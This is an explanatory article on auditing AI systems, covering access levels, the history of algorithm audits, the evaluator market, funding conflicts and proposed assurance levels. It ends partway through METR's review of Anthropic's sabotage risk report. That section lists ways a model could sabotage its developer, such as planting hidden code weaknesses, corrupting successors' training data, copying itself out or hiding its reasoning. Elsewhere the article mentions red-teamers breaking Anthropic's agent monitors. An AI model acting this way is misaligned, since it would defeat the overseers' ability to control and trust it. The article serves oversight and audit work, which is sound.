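# Auditing and independent verification of AI systems: the profession, the market and the limits

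## What is an AI audit?

In an AI audit, an auditor collects evidence about an AI system, or the company that develops it, and reports an opinion on whether it meets stated criteria. People who have to rely on an AI system they cannot inspect, such as customers, insurers and regulators, want that opinion for much the same reason that investors want audited accounts. The company knows far more about its product than they do, and it gains from describing it favourably.

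Other industries settled the meaning of "audit" long ago. *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), describes an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process for obtaining objective evidence and judging how far an organisation fulfils the audit criteria. The criteria are requirements that can come from a law, a contract, an industry standard or the organisation's own policies. Evidence means records, statements of fact or other information that is relevant to the criteria and that someone else could verify. The auditor reaches a conclusion after considering all the findings. Accountants use a similar scheme. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, lists a suitable subject, suitable criteria, sufficient evidence, a written report and a relationship between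 three parties: the auditor, whoever is responsible for the subject, and the people who will use the report.

Suppose a developer states that its chatbot will not explain how to make a biological weapon. A researcher who sends the chatbot 1,000 such requests and counts the harmful answers has carried out an evaluation, a test of what a system can do or tends to do. An auditor checking the same statement first has to define what would count as keeping the promise, such as whether it means no usable instructions ever or fewer than one lapse in 1,000 attempts, and whether it applies only in English. The evidence would include the test and other material, such as records showing that the version tested is the version customers use. At the end, the auditor signs a written opinion. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, add that checking a company's claims is of little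 use if the claims are trivial, such as saying only that it "thought about safety" before release, so they want audits to apply outside standards as well.

Certification is narrower than an audit. ISO's *Conformity assessment*, a plain-language guide, describes it as written assurance from an independent body that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. An audit often precedes a certificate, but it can also end in a mixed opinion, with reservations and a list of faults to fix. The vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 17000, which Gaia-X's *Attestation* reproduces, uses "declaration" for a company's statement about itself and "certification" for a third party's, and notes that neither provides a legal guarantee by itself.

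Under ISO's scheme, a first-party audit is internal, done by the organisation or on its behalf. A second-party audit is done by somebody with an interest in the organisation, typically a customer checking a supplier, and a third-party audit by an independent body such as a certification firm or a government regulator. A company's own testing is therefore first-party work, and arguably remains so when outsiders help with it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of OpenAI's Red-Teaming Network, whose outside researchers supported the company's internal evaluations (red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults).

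AI policy usually follows ISO in using "third party" to mean an examiner that neither built the system nor is buying it. Not all practitioners number the parties this way. In *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, an article from Fathom (the sponsor of a California bill on AI auditing), Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN calls audit firms the second party and places the accreditors who supervise them above that. Neither usage specifies who pays the examiner.

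### Systems that nobody wrote line by line

In a traditional computer program, a programmer writes the instructions. A bank's program might refuse every applicant whose debts exceed half their income, and an auditor could find that rule in the code. A learned system has no such line of code to read, because its developers choose a large mathematical formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and use a training program to fit them to data. The program runs the formula on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. For the model underneath a chatbot, the basic task is to predict the next piece of a text. After an enormous number of repetitions, the result is a file of numbers, billions of them in a large model.

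A tiny model of this kind is readable. If a credit score equals 0.5 times income minus 0.8 times debt, anyone can see that debt counts against the applicant, and by how much. A large model passes its numbers through many layers of calculation, and a single weight has no meaning that an auditor could look up. Publishing the whole file would not explain to an applicant why they were refused. Traceability, which means establishing which data and which internal steps produced a given output, is itself a research problem.

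Fathom compares this with what older kinds of auditor examine. A financial auditor works on a fixed set of books at a defined date. A product tester works on an object, such as a toaster, that generally behaves the same way from one day to the next. The comparison slightly overstates how complete older audits are, since financial auditors do not check every entry, and ISO expects audit evidence in general to rest on samples. But a ledger has a finite number of entries, each of which should match an invoice or a payment, so auditors can infer something definite about the rest from a random sample. Nobody can list all the requests that users might type into a chatbot, so evaluators must rely on rules of thumb about which inputs are worth trying, as Casper and colleagues point out.

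Language models usually choose each word partly by chance, so the same question can get a sound answer one time and a harmful one the next. If a fault appears at random in one of every 1,000 runs, a test of 100 runs has about a 90% chance of missing it, and it takes roughly 3,000 runs to reduce that chance to 5%.

Unlike a company's accounts for a past year, an AI system can keep changing after it is audited. Developers adjust the model, the software around it and the instructions they give it, and users find new uses for it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. They want each finding to list the assumptions it depends on, and to lapse automatically when a key assumption fails.

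AI agents are also difficult to audit because they carry out tasks, such as booking travel or processing an insurance claim, through a series of actions. The series can do harm even when no single step looks alarming. Small error rates also accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors, finishes a 20-step task without a mistake only about 82% of the time. Shea Brown, whose firm BABL AI sells AI audits, told Fathom that agents are the hardest systems to test because they can meet so many different situations. If the client hasn't built a way to run repeatable tests, Brown said, an outside auditor can at best attack the system or test small components and then judge whether the whole is probably safe.

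### Black, grey and white boxes

How much an auditor can learn about a system depends heavily on how much access the developer gives. In the scheme of Casper and colleagues, black-box access lets the auditor send inputs and read outputs, as any customer can. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inside, such as the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next word, or some of its activations, the numbers it computes while handling an input. White-box access is full access. The auditor can see the weights, all the activations and the gradients (which show how the output would shift if a number inside the model changed slightly), and can fine-tune the model, meaning train it further, to see what emerges. De facto white-box access falls between grey-box and white-box access, and lets the auditor run any analysis on the model but not copy it.

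They also define a separate category, outside-the-box access, which covers source code, training data, documentation and the results of the company's own tests. Brundage and colleagues instead count training data as part of white-box access, so a reader who finds the term "white-box access" in an audit report still needs to know exactly what the auditor saw.

While lobbying the European Union in 2021, Google maintained that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient*, Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated. One of their objections is that the parts of a system are invisible from outside. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the model itself may have learned to refuse, or a separate filter may have blocked its answer. The user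 cannot tell which happened, but the difference matters a great deal if a thief copies the model and runs it without the filter. A developer that knows the test questions can also correct the answers to those questions without fixing the underlying fault.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box testing as the minimum for an audit. It argues that querying the system gives concrete evidence about the particular system under audit and shows how it would behave in practice, which documents alone cannot do. The two positions are compatible because black-box testing is necessary but, for many purposes, insufficient. Audits have often gone no further than this minimum, and in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues still described black-box access as typical of most third-party evaluations.

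### From flight listings to general-purpose models

Disputes over what an algorithm secretly does are older than systems trained on data. American Airlines launched SABRE, a computerised reservation system, in 1960, and by the mid-1970s travel agents across the United States were using its terminals to book seats on most airlines. American's staff learned that agents tended to pick the first flight on the screen, and then chose ranking criteria that favoured American's flights, a practice known inside the company as "screen science". *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) recounts how travel agents and competitors noticed that the top result was often an American flight that took much longer and cost more than the alternatives. The airline's president, Robert Crandall, did not deny favouring American's flights when he was called before Congress, and testified that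 doing so was the competitive reason for creating the system.

A good deal of money depended on the order of that list. According to *Airline Competition* (1986), a study by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, SABRE and United Airlines' rival system Apollo together accounted for 70% of the domestic revenue that travel agents booked, and biased screens moved passengers to the airlines that owned the systems. Federal rules that took effect in November 1984 required unbiased displays and made system owners tell anyone who asked which criteria determined the order of the flights and how much weight each had.

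That remedy suited a program with written rules. The owner of a learned system could hand over every weight, and the recipient would still have no list of criteria. The 1984 rules also did not remove the owners' advantage. In 1988 GAO told Congress that the Department of Transportation had found airlines with reservation systems still earning substantial extra revenue. The department attributed this to friendly business relations between an airline and the agents who subscribed to its system. An auditor who checked only whether the screen was neutral would have missed this advantage.

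Sandvig and colleagues used the SABRE affair to argue for regular audits of online platforms. Their model was the social science "audit study", a field experiment that detects discrimination, rather than the accountant's audit. For example, researchers send employers equivalent job applications, some under the name Emily and others under Lakisha, and compare the replies. Economists at the US housing department developed the method in the 1970s to measure racial discrimination by landlords. The people being studied do not know about the audit, and it produces a measurement rather than a signed opinion. Much of what journalists and academics call algorithm auditing descends from this tradition, which helps to explain why the word "audit" covers such different activities.

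The best-known case is a 2016 study by the American newsroom ProPublica of COMPAS, a commercial algorithm that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes. Jeff Larson and colleagues compared the scores of Black and white people. According to *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of the auditing bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the algorithm rated Black people as more likely to reoffend even when the comparison controlled for earlier crimes, age, gender and whether the person did in fact reoffend. The study led to a reassessment of the algorithm's use. The researchers needed only the scores and a record of what happened afterwards, without seeing inside the algorithm.

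COMPAS also shows that an audit's result depends on its criterion. ProPublica tested whether people who were alike in the relevant respects received similar scores. An auditor could instead have tested whether high scorers reoffended more often than low scorers, and a score can pass that test while failing ProPublica's. Both results would be correct, so a judge told only that the algorithm had been audited would not know which question the audit had answered.

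SABRE and COMPAS each did a single job, but the chatbots that spread after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 run on general-purpose models. The same model can be used for customer service, clinical work and loan decisions, and a good result means something different in each. Attention moved towards what a model could do for any user, including helping with cyberattacks or weapons. Meanwhile, the leading developers kept most details of their models private, whereas academic researchers had mostly studied models whose weights, data and methods were open. Casper and colleagues found in January 2024 that companies carried out most evaluations of such models themselves and chose what to disclose. Some companies voluntarily allowed outside examinations, but as far as was publicly known, the examiners had little more than black-box access. There were no widely adopted norms for their work.

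Governments also began testing models before release, through the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Brundage and colleagues credit the two bodies with finding safety problems that developers then fixed. At least one developer, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also changed its position. In March 2024 it expected third-party testing to become a legal requirement eventually, but thought the standards to test against were not yet obvious. By June 2026, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted mandatory third-party testing of models above a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control and the automation of AI research, and a model that failed could be blocked from release.

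An audit that only tests the model may be too narrow. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors must also examine the company, because harm can come from models it uses only internally, from poor security, or from managers' poor decisions. They propose four AI Assurance Levels, which rank how much confidence an audit supports. The lowest level involves time-limited checks of one system, and the highest involves continuous scrutiny that could rule out significant deception by the company. They judge the top two levels not yet feasible.

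## Who are the AI auditors, and who pays them?

The number of AI auditors depends on what counts as one. Andrew Freedman, chief executive of Fathom, estimated in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that the field of AI evaluation consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Two years earlier, the UK government counted 524 firms selling AI assurance in the UK alone. Its count included sellers of advice, training and software, and many companies that build AI themselves.

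### What the providers sell

Small nonprofits do much of the independent testing of the most advanced models. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies AI agents to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It started inside another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and took its present name in December 2023. METR's *Updates* cover tests of new models before release and reviews of single chapters of Anthropic's risk reports. In March 2026 METR reported that a staff member had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. The reviews of the risk reports come closest to an audit, because in them METR judges whether Anthropic's own argument for safety is sound.

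Other evaluators focus on particular dangers. SecureBio tests what models can do in biology, and Apollo Research examines whether a model could secretly work against its developers. Transluce, a research nonprofit, builds tools for studying how models behave.

Specialist firms mostly serve businesses that use AI. BABL AI has audited and certified AI systems since 2018, according to Werner (2025, *BABL AI Supports California's Groundbreaking AI Auditor Enrollment Bill*), and also sells consulting and online courses. Humane Intelligence designs tests for risks that no existing test covers. Its founder, Rumman Chowdhury, told Fathom about a client in the car industry that feared its AI system would distract drivers. Humane Intelligence had to define distraction in a measurable way before it could test for it. Chowdhury said she helps clients define a good result "a hundred percent of the time".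 This makes each test relevant, but it means nobody can compare one firm's results with another's. Vals AI, a for-profit startup, builds benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) that measure how well models do the work of particular industries.

Accountancy firms have long experience of giving opinions that other people rely on. EY, one of the Big Four, offers AI assessments. In the foreword to EY's *AI assessments*, Lee White, chief executive of the International Federation of Accountants, argues that accountants are already equipped to evaluate systems and apply consistent frameworks. However, White represents accountants, and these are general skills. Fathom thinks the expertise is split between one community that understands independence, evidence and the discipline of standing behind a written opinion, and another that understands how AI systems fail.

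The consulting firm Accenture entered the field through Faculty, its specialist AI business. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Faculty's staff would work inside Anthropic to test its safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values.

The British Standards Institution, one of the certification bodies, sells a service that examines algorithms, models and datasets. It uses an ISO standard to keep its bias measurements consistent across clients.

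Government institutes test AI systems as a public service. Nine countries and the European Union belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of such institutes formed in November 2024 and since refocused on the science of measurement. Its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) describes third-party evaluators as crucial to trusted adoption of advanced AI, so its members evidently don't expect to do all the testing themselves.

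### Is it a profession yet?

Certified public accountants in the United States need a licence. They may not audit a company in which they have a financial stake, and can face professional penalties if they do. Companies and auditors work from the same published accounting principles, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the audit firms. As Fathom recounts, the United States built this system over decades, starting with the securities laws of 1933 and 1934 and adding to it after Enron and WorldCom collapsed.

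AI auditing has only parts of the same structure. techUK, the British technology trade association, complains in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap takes its next step* that the field has no agreed description of the skills an auditor needs, no clear career path and no professional body to uphold standards. Shea Brown of BABL AI told Fathom that clients can't tell who is able to do the work, because impressive LinkedIn profiles don't show whether someone has ever carried out an audit.

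Buyers can look for several credentials, which test very different things. ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for an organisation's AI management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities and risk reviews it uses to govern AI. A certificate shows that the organisation has such a system and follows it. A company could earn one and still release a chatbot that gives dangerous advice, because the certifier examines how the company manages AI rather than how each model behaves. ISO/IEC 42006 applies to the certifiers and covers their staff's competence and how they run these audits. National accreditation bodies oversee the certifiers. UKAS, the British one, is developing accreditation for firms that certify against ISO/IEC 42001.

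ISACA, an association of information technology auditors, offers an exam-based credential called Advanced in AI Audit to people who already hold a recognised audit qualification. The exam covers AI governance and risk, the running of AI systems, and audit tools and techniques. It tests knowledge, so a candidate can pass without having found a fault in a real model. The International Association of Algorithmic Auditors, of which Brown is a founding member, brings together practitioners from industry, academia and civil society to develop audit frameworks. Auditors do not have to join it to sell audits.

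The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group chaired by Transluce's head of governance, Conrad Stosz, sets minimum operating conditions for evaluations in its first standard, AEF-1. Evaluators who adopt it answer a list of questions about how they worked and what conflicts of interest they had. SecureBio disclosed under AEF-1 that it had agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model for five business days before its release, but got only four. It also disclosed that it had narrowed its assessment, and that the standard describes at least 20 business days as often necessary. No one could penalise SecureBio or OpenAI for the shortfall, but readers of the results know how rushed the test was, which is more than they learn from most published evaluations. Some staff at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) helped to write AEF-1, but AVERI's head, Miles Brundage, who is also the lead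 author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, calls it an early "bronze standard" in *The Launch of AVERI*.

The most deliberate attempt to create a profession is British. In the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), officials concluded that the quality of existing AI assurance certificates was hard to establish, and that no organisation with UKAS accreditation issued any of them. They considered three remedies:

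- certifying or registering individual practitioners
- certifying particular processes, such as a bias audit
- accrediting whole firms

The government preferred to start with individual auditors, before processes or firms. Best practice is still changing, so a certificate for a process might suggest a consensus that does not exist, and would make the process harder to update. Certification can also be slow and expensive. Under the Common Criteria, an older scheme for security products, approval took six months to a year on average, and many firms did not take part because of the cost. Accrediting firms would require more standards than are available now.

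Starting with individuals is also difficult, because someone has to decide what they should know. The government and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, studied the skills of AI auditors. Every audit role required knowledge of risks, regulation and the client's sector. People who audit governance also needed skills in leadership and strategy, while those who assess the technology needed a much deeper understanding of complex AI systems, so one exam would probably serve neither group well. Firms were training auditors in-house because outside courses were expensive or of little practical use.

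A consortium under BCS, the British chartered institute for IT, is responsible for writing a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework. The consortium has an initial term of one year, and its members include UKAS and the British Standards Institution, according to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*. The government intends to introduce a certification or registration scheme later, perhaps starting with auditors because their work is relatively mature.

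Even if all this succeeds, a voluntary code won't make bad AI auditors fear losing the right to practise, as bad accountants do. California has passed a law creating a public register of AI auditors, but there is no general equivalent. Brundage suggests a PCAOB for AI that could fine auditors and withdraw their accreditation. It would pay more than a government department so that it could recruit people with the technical skill to supervise auditors.

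### Money and staff

In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Contributions to METR in all of 2024 came to $13.6 million, according to CNBC (2026). METR's funding has grown, but the two figures are not quite comparable because donors may pay commitments over several years. In October 2024, for instance, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a single philanthropic initiative, more than all the contributions recorded for that year.

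Vals AI announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026 and grew from eight employees to about 30 during the year. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million by its launch in January. AVERI is a think tank that promotes audits and runs pilot projects, and it does not intend to become a regular auditor. Its goal was $13 million, enough for 14 staff and two years of operations, or roughly $460,000 per person per year with all costs included. At the same rate, METR's $71 million would support 50 people for about three years.

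METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff and recruits from the same small pool of people as the leading AI companies, which employ thousands and have raised tens of billions of dollars. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, has written that the group needs people who might otherwise work at those companies, because safety arguments are increasingly complex to follow, and that the pay there limits its hiring. A single assignment can also take up much of a small organisation's staff time. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo Research's assessment at OpenAI occupies six people for four months, equal to two years of one person's work.

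The British market looks huge next to these numbers. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), estimates that the 524 firms employed 12,572 people and generated £1.01 billion of gross value added (roughly, sales minus the cost of goods and services bought from other firms). The department had commissioned a consultancy to produce the estimate, as Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* describes.

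The consultancy sorted suppliers into four groups. Only 84 of the 524 were specialised AI assurance companies, and they accounted for £360 million of the value. Another 225, more than two-fifths of the total, were AI developers, 182 were diversified firms with other lines of business, and 33 were companies that had built assurance tools for their own use of AI. The count left out nonprofits, universities and research organisations because they do not provide commercial services. The count is a reasonable measure of commercial activity connected with trustworthy AI, but a poor guide to the number of independent auditors. In its 2025 roadmap, the government acknowledged that third-party firms were a relatively small part of the market.

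The forecasts deserve even more caution. In November 2024 DSIT projected that the market could reach £6.53 billion by 2035 if it kept growing at about the rate of the previous five years. That implies about 18% a year for 11 years. Ten months later the government gave a figure of £18.8 billion for the same year, which requires growth of about 30% a year and was conditional on barriers to AI adoption coming down. DSIT's estimate of unmet demand was similarly imprecise, ranging from £1.08 billion to £5.05 billion.

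### Who pays, and what the payer wants

Apollo Research generally charges the companies it works for. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it argues that evaluators should earn a fair market rate, as their counterparts in established industries do. It refuses fees that depend on the result, turns down grants and investments from companies it evaluates, and excludes staff who have a financial interest in the client. These rules prevent the crudest conflicts, but the firm still has an interest in being hired again. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor might ask after an unfavourable report, "Is my business going to dry up?" Freedman fears that evaluators who depend on the large AI companies for revenue will start approving whatever they are shown. A field experiment with pollution auditors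 in India supports this concern.

Anthropic pays for Faculty's work directly, and Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote the use of Anthropic's AI tools in large companies. A damaging finding by Faculty could therefore hurt Accenture's sales elsewhere. NPR found no mention of this possible conflict in either company's press releases. Accountancy and consulting firms are the most likely to face such conflicts because they sell many other services to the same clients.

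METR relies on donations and has not accepted money from AI companies. Barnes once wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR now refuses any donation made by, or at the direction of, employees of the leading developers. AVERI accepts money from those developers' current and former non-executive staff, though no single donor provides most of its funding.

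METR refuses AI companies' money, but it is not independent of them. It makes heavy use of free access to their models, and it disclosed in one report that this access, together with its work on unreleased models, "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". Some METR staff on that project had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies, and METR worked from a research centre that also hosted some of those employees. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that some career overlap is probably unavoidable when the necessary expertise is so scarce. Another weakness of philanthropic funding is that donors decide which risks receive attention and can move on to another cause.

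A common fund would make evaluators less dependent on any one client. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading companies pay into an AI Assessment Fund, and that their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, convene its founding members to provide the first money. Anthropic likewise said, in a blog post quoted by CNBC, that long-term funding should come from "pooled or government sources". A company that disliked a report could then no longer punish the evaluator by cancelling a contract. But the companies as a group might still prefer gentle evaluators, and a fund convened by their industry body gives them a say in who gets the money. They could also stop contributing. A compulsory levy, with someone other than the companies choosing the evaluators, would deal with both problems, but it would need a law.

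Governments already pay for some of this work. METR earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office, and the UK AI Security Institute is one of its donors. The British government has set aside £11 million for new assurance methods. Public money means auditors don't need to please a client, but governments have their own aims. The British roadmap is partly an industrial policy, meant to attract businesses adopting AI to the UK, and a government with that goal may not welcome an audit that delays a popular product.

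Insurers have perhaps the clearest financial interest in accuracy, since they pay if an insured system causes a loss. Brundage told Kahn that insurers could make an audit a condition of cover, for AI companies or for businesses that depend on AI. However, an insurer cares about the losses its policies cover, which may be a small share of the damage from a very serious accident. It also wants to sell policies. The AI Underwriting Company, a specialist insurer, writes standards for AI and has given money to AVERI, which promotes the audits that would check compliance with them. If an insurer requires an audit but lets the insured company choose and pay the auditor, the auditor again has a conflict of interest.

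### The charge of a shared ideology

Some critics suspect evaluators of bias for reasons unrelated to their clients. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, by Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg, reported that Trump administration officials had distrusted the groups best suited to reviewing AI models because of the groups' ideological leanings. Many safety reviewers have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good. Eastland writes that its supporters generally favour slowing AI development because they fear human extinction. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". By September 2026, Trump had nevertheless endorsed outside auditors in a voluntary accord with the largest AI companies.

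METR has ties to the effective altruism movement. Barnes appealed for donations to METR on the Effective Altruism Forum, and METR cites the possibility that humanity loses control of AI in explaining its mission. Some of its donors are funds linked to the movement, but others are well outside it, including the Pew Charitable Trusts and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street.

Brundage replies that the case for audits does not depend on beliefs about extinction. Industries grew up to make electrical goods and online payments safe, and their founders weren't "doomers" about electricity or the internet. In Brundage's view, anyone who regards AI as an ordinary technology should still object to companies auditing their own systems. This is a good argument for having auditors, but it doesn't quite answer the complaint about these particular ones. Settling that would require evidence on whether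 their results lean towards alarm.

At least some researchers who might be expected to emphasise the danger of AI do not. Alex Mallen works at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI. Mallen told NPR there was now fairly strong evidence that when current systems cheat at a task, they are not pursuing a long-term goal beyond it. Shared beliefs probably influence what groups choose to test more than what they conclude. A group that worries about loss of control will study whether an agent can escape monitoring before it studies whether a lender's model treats applicants fairly, and a small field with similar donors may leave questions like the second unstudied. Brundage would put people from audit firms, cybersecurity companies, safety nonprofits and universities on the same team, mainly to combine their skills, but this would also bring together people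 with different assumptions.

A self-described member of the AI safety community, who shares the evaluators' fears, makes the opposite accusation in *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, arguing that evaluations by groups such as METR and Apollo Research have ended up helping the AI companies.

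## What does an auditor examine, and how sure can the verdict be?

How much an audit helps the public, as opposed to the company, depends on what the auditor examined and what they had to take on trust. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose answers to both questions for companies developing "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best.

### Auditing the whole company

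They want auditors to cover four kinds of risk. Intentional misuse is the use of AI to do harm, for instance through fraud or a cyberattack. Unintended system behaviour includes accidents, such as an agent permanently deleting important files, and systems pursuing goals their developers never intended. Information security covers theft of a model's weights or customers' data, and tampering with a model. Emergent social phenomena covers harm that grows out of people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence or encouragement to self-harm. In each category, the auditor would check the company's claims and compare its conduct with its policies, the law and good industry practice.

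To test this list, Brundage and colleagues went through the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a catalogue of harms involving AI. Every entry fitted one of the four categories except those about other kinds of AI, such as Waymo's self-driving cars, and those without very significant harm, such as a book on machine learning with invented citations. This is a fair check on harms that have already happened and been noticed, but a weaker one on slow or diffuse harms. The framework deliberately leaves out some of these, such as people gradually losing skills that they hand over to AI.

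An auditor could cover all four categories for one chatbot and still misjudge the company that makes it. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, which means treating a true finding about one part of the company as a finding about the whole. Suppose an auditor correctly finds that a company's public chatbot refuses to help with cyberattacks. The company may also run an internal research model with wider permissions that the auditor never saw ("portfolio blindness"). Or its engineers may loosen a filter or connect the chatbot to a new tool the following week, changing how the product behaves without changing the weights ("configuration drift").

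A system can also be unsafe even when each of its parts seems safe on its own. A model that refuses a harmful request in a single chat may still carry it out as part of an agent. Conversely, strong controls around a worrying model can keep it fairly safe. A company may also defend its public service well but leave the servers that hold its model weights exposed, so that a thief could bypass every safeguard the auditor tested. According to Brundage and colleagues, at least two leading developers have already had AI research stolen.

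To address this, they propose examining the models and surrounding software together with the computing hardware and how the company makes decisions. Records of how a company used its chips can reveal an undisclosed large training run, and a company that can't account for its chips may not fully understand its own activities. Evidence about decision-making, such as who wrote a safety document and what pressure they were under, helps the auditor judge how much to trust the document.

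Widening an audit makes it less precise. Anka Reuel, a Stanford doctoral student and co-author of the framework, told NPR that each step from a model to a system to several interacting agents adds sources of variance to the result. "It's a mess," she said. An auditor can count how often a chatbot refuses dangerous requests, but has no comparable way to measure whether managers would delay a profitable release. A verdict on the company is closer to what the public wants to know, but it depends more on the auditor's judgement.

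### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues therefore want every audit report to state its AI Assurance Level (AAL). At higher levels, the auditor checks more things directly and takes less on trust. The costs below are loose estimates. The dates are forecasts from January 2026, and those for the upper two levels assumed significant investment soon.

| Level | Duration | Access to AI systems | Rough cost | Feasible when? |
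|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks | Black-box access to several versions of a system, including the model's written reasoning | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access to one or more systems, with power to remove safeguards | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
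| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | As AAL-3, plus tamper-evident records from across the hardware | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, an auditor runs its own tests on one system, makes a limited attempt to break the safeguards, reads documents that the company supplies and interviews a few key staff. It takes the company's statements largely at face value, including those about how the model was trained. This is enough to catch dangerous abilities that show up under standard tests, or glaring gaps between a company's policies and its paperwork. The auditor would probably miss abilities that take unusual skill to draw out, and anything the company deliberately hid. It could suitably conclude, for example, that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Brundage and colleagues concede that such work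 would not qualify as an audit by the standards of some other industries.

At AAL-2, the company's documents help the auditor decide where to look, but the verdict depends mainly on direct evidence. The auditor repeats a sample of the company's internal tests, confirms that it is examining the model customers use, and compares written policy with records of decisions and with what staff in several departments say. It can then report, for example, that it reproduced the company's test results and that managers followed the release procedure for this model. This work would expose a company that was careless or published only its favourable results. The auditor still has to assume that its samples are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving it, so it could miss a secret training run. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the starting point for frontier AI in general, and AAL-2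 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

An auditor at AAL-3 could examine any system or decision, follow training runs and releases as they happened, and read internal messages about safety. Someone other than the company would have to pay. The auditor could report that it had seen every major training run, and that records of computing power ruled out secret runs above an agreed size. The verdict would still depend on the monitoring tools working, and on at least one member of an audit team drawn from several firms being honest and competent. When the stakes were very high, a reader who believed the company would exploit any chance to cheat might reasonably want stronger assurance.

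AAL-4 is meant to satisfy that reader. Brundage and colleagues borrow from how arms control treaties are verified, and suggest that such audits could one day check an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China. Several independently chosen teams would make unannounced inspections, test hardware to destruction to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers who reveal undeclared computing power. They could then determine whether the company had complied with agreed restrictions, even if it had tried to hide violations. The remaining doubts would concern entirely new methods of cheating and undiscovered flaws in well-studied cryptography.

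The upper two levels depend on tools that are still immature, especially those for proving that a company has left nothing out. The scale also combines factors that can vary independently. An auditor might have deep access for two weeks or shallow access for two years, and a single grade would not show which unless the report also described the work.

### When a finding lapses

A verdict at any level is valid only while the assumptions behind it hold. Brundage and colleagues say these validity conditions include the model version, the safety settings and the ways customers can reach the system, and that each certificate should define which changes require another review. If an auditor certified a chatbot that could not browse the web and the company then switched browsing on, the certificate would lapse or drop to a lower level until the auditor had reviewed the change. Similarly, in aviation,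 an organisation must apply to amend its certificate if changes mean that it no longer meets the requirements.

Parts of a company change at different speeds, so auditors would review them at different intervals. Governance and safety culture might need a thorough review once or twice a year. Each training run, release or serious incident would prompt its own review, and automatic monitoring would track the product's day-to-day behaviour.

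Deciding which changes matter is hard. Financial auditors have thresholds for how large an error must be before it counts, but AI auditors have not agreed on how much a model's abilities must grow before an old finding stops applying. If the threshold is too low, certificates will lapse with every minor update and customers will learn to ignore the notices, while a threshold that is too high will leave customers relying on findings that no longer describe the product. Someone also has to notice the change, and after an AAL-1 audit the auditor is usually no longer there to do so. One low-tech solution that Brundage and colleagues mention is to place auditors inside the company, as US regulators do at the largest financial institutions.

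### One audit in detail

Brundage and colleagues, three of whom work at METR, consider METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) one of the first AAL-1 audits. Anthropic had argued in the report that the risk of sabotage from its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models, which were already in public use, was very low but not negligible. Sabotage here means a model acting on its own, against its developer's intentions, in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe.

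Anthropic considered nine ways in which this might happen. For example, a model could plant hidden weaknesses in code, corrupt the training data of its successors or copy itself outside the company. Anthropic made three general claims against all nine. Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, especially those that took more than tens of minutes of independent work. It could not reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks. And it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next.

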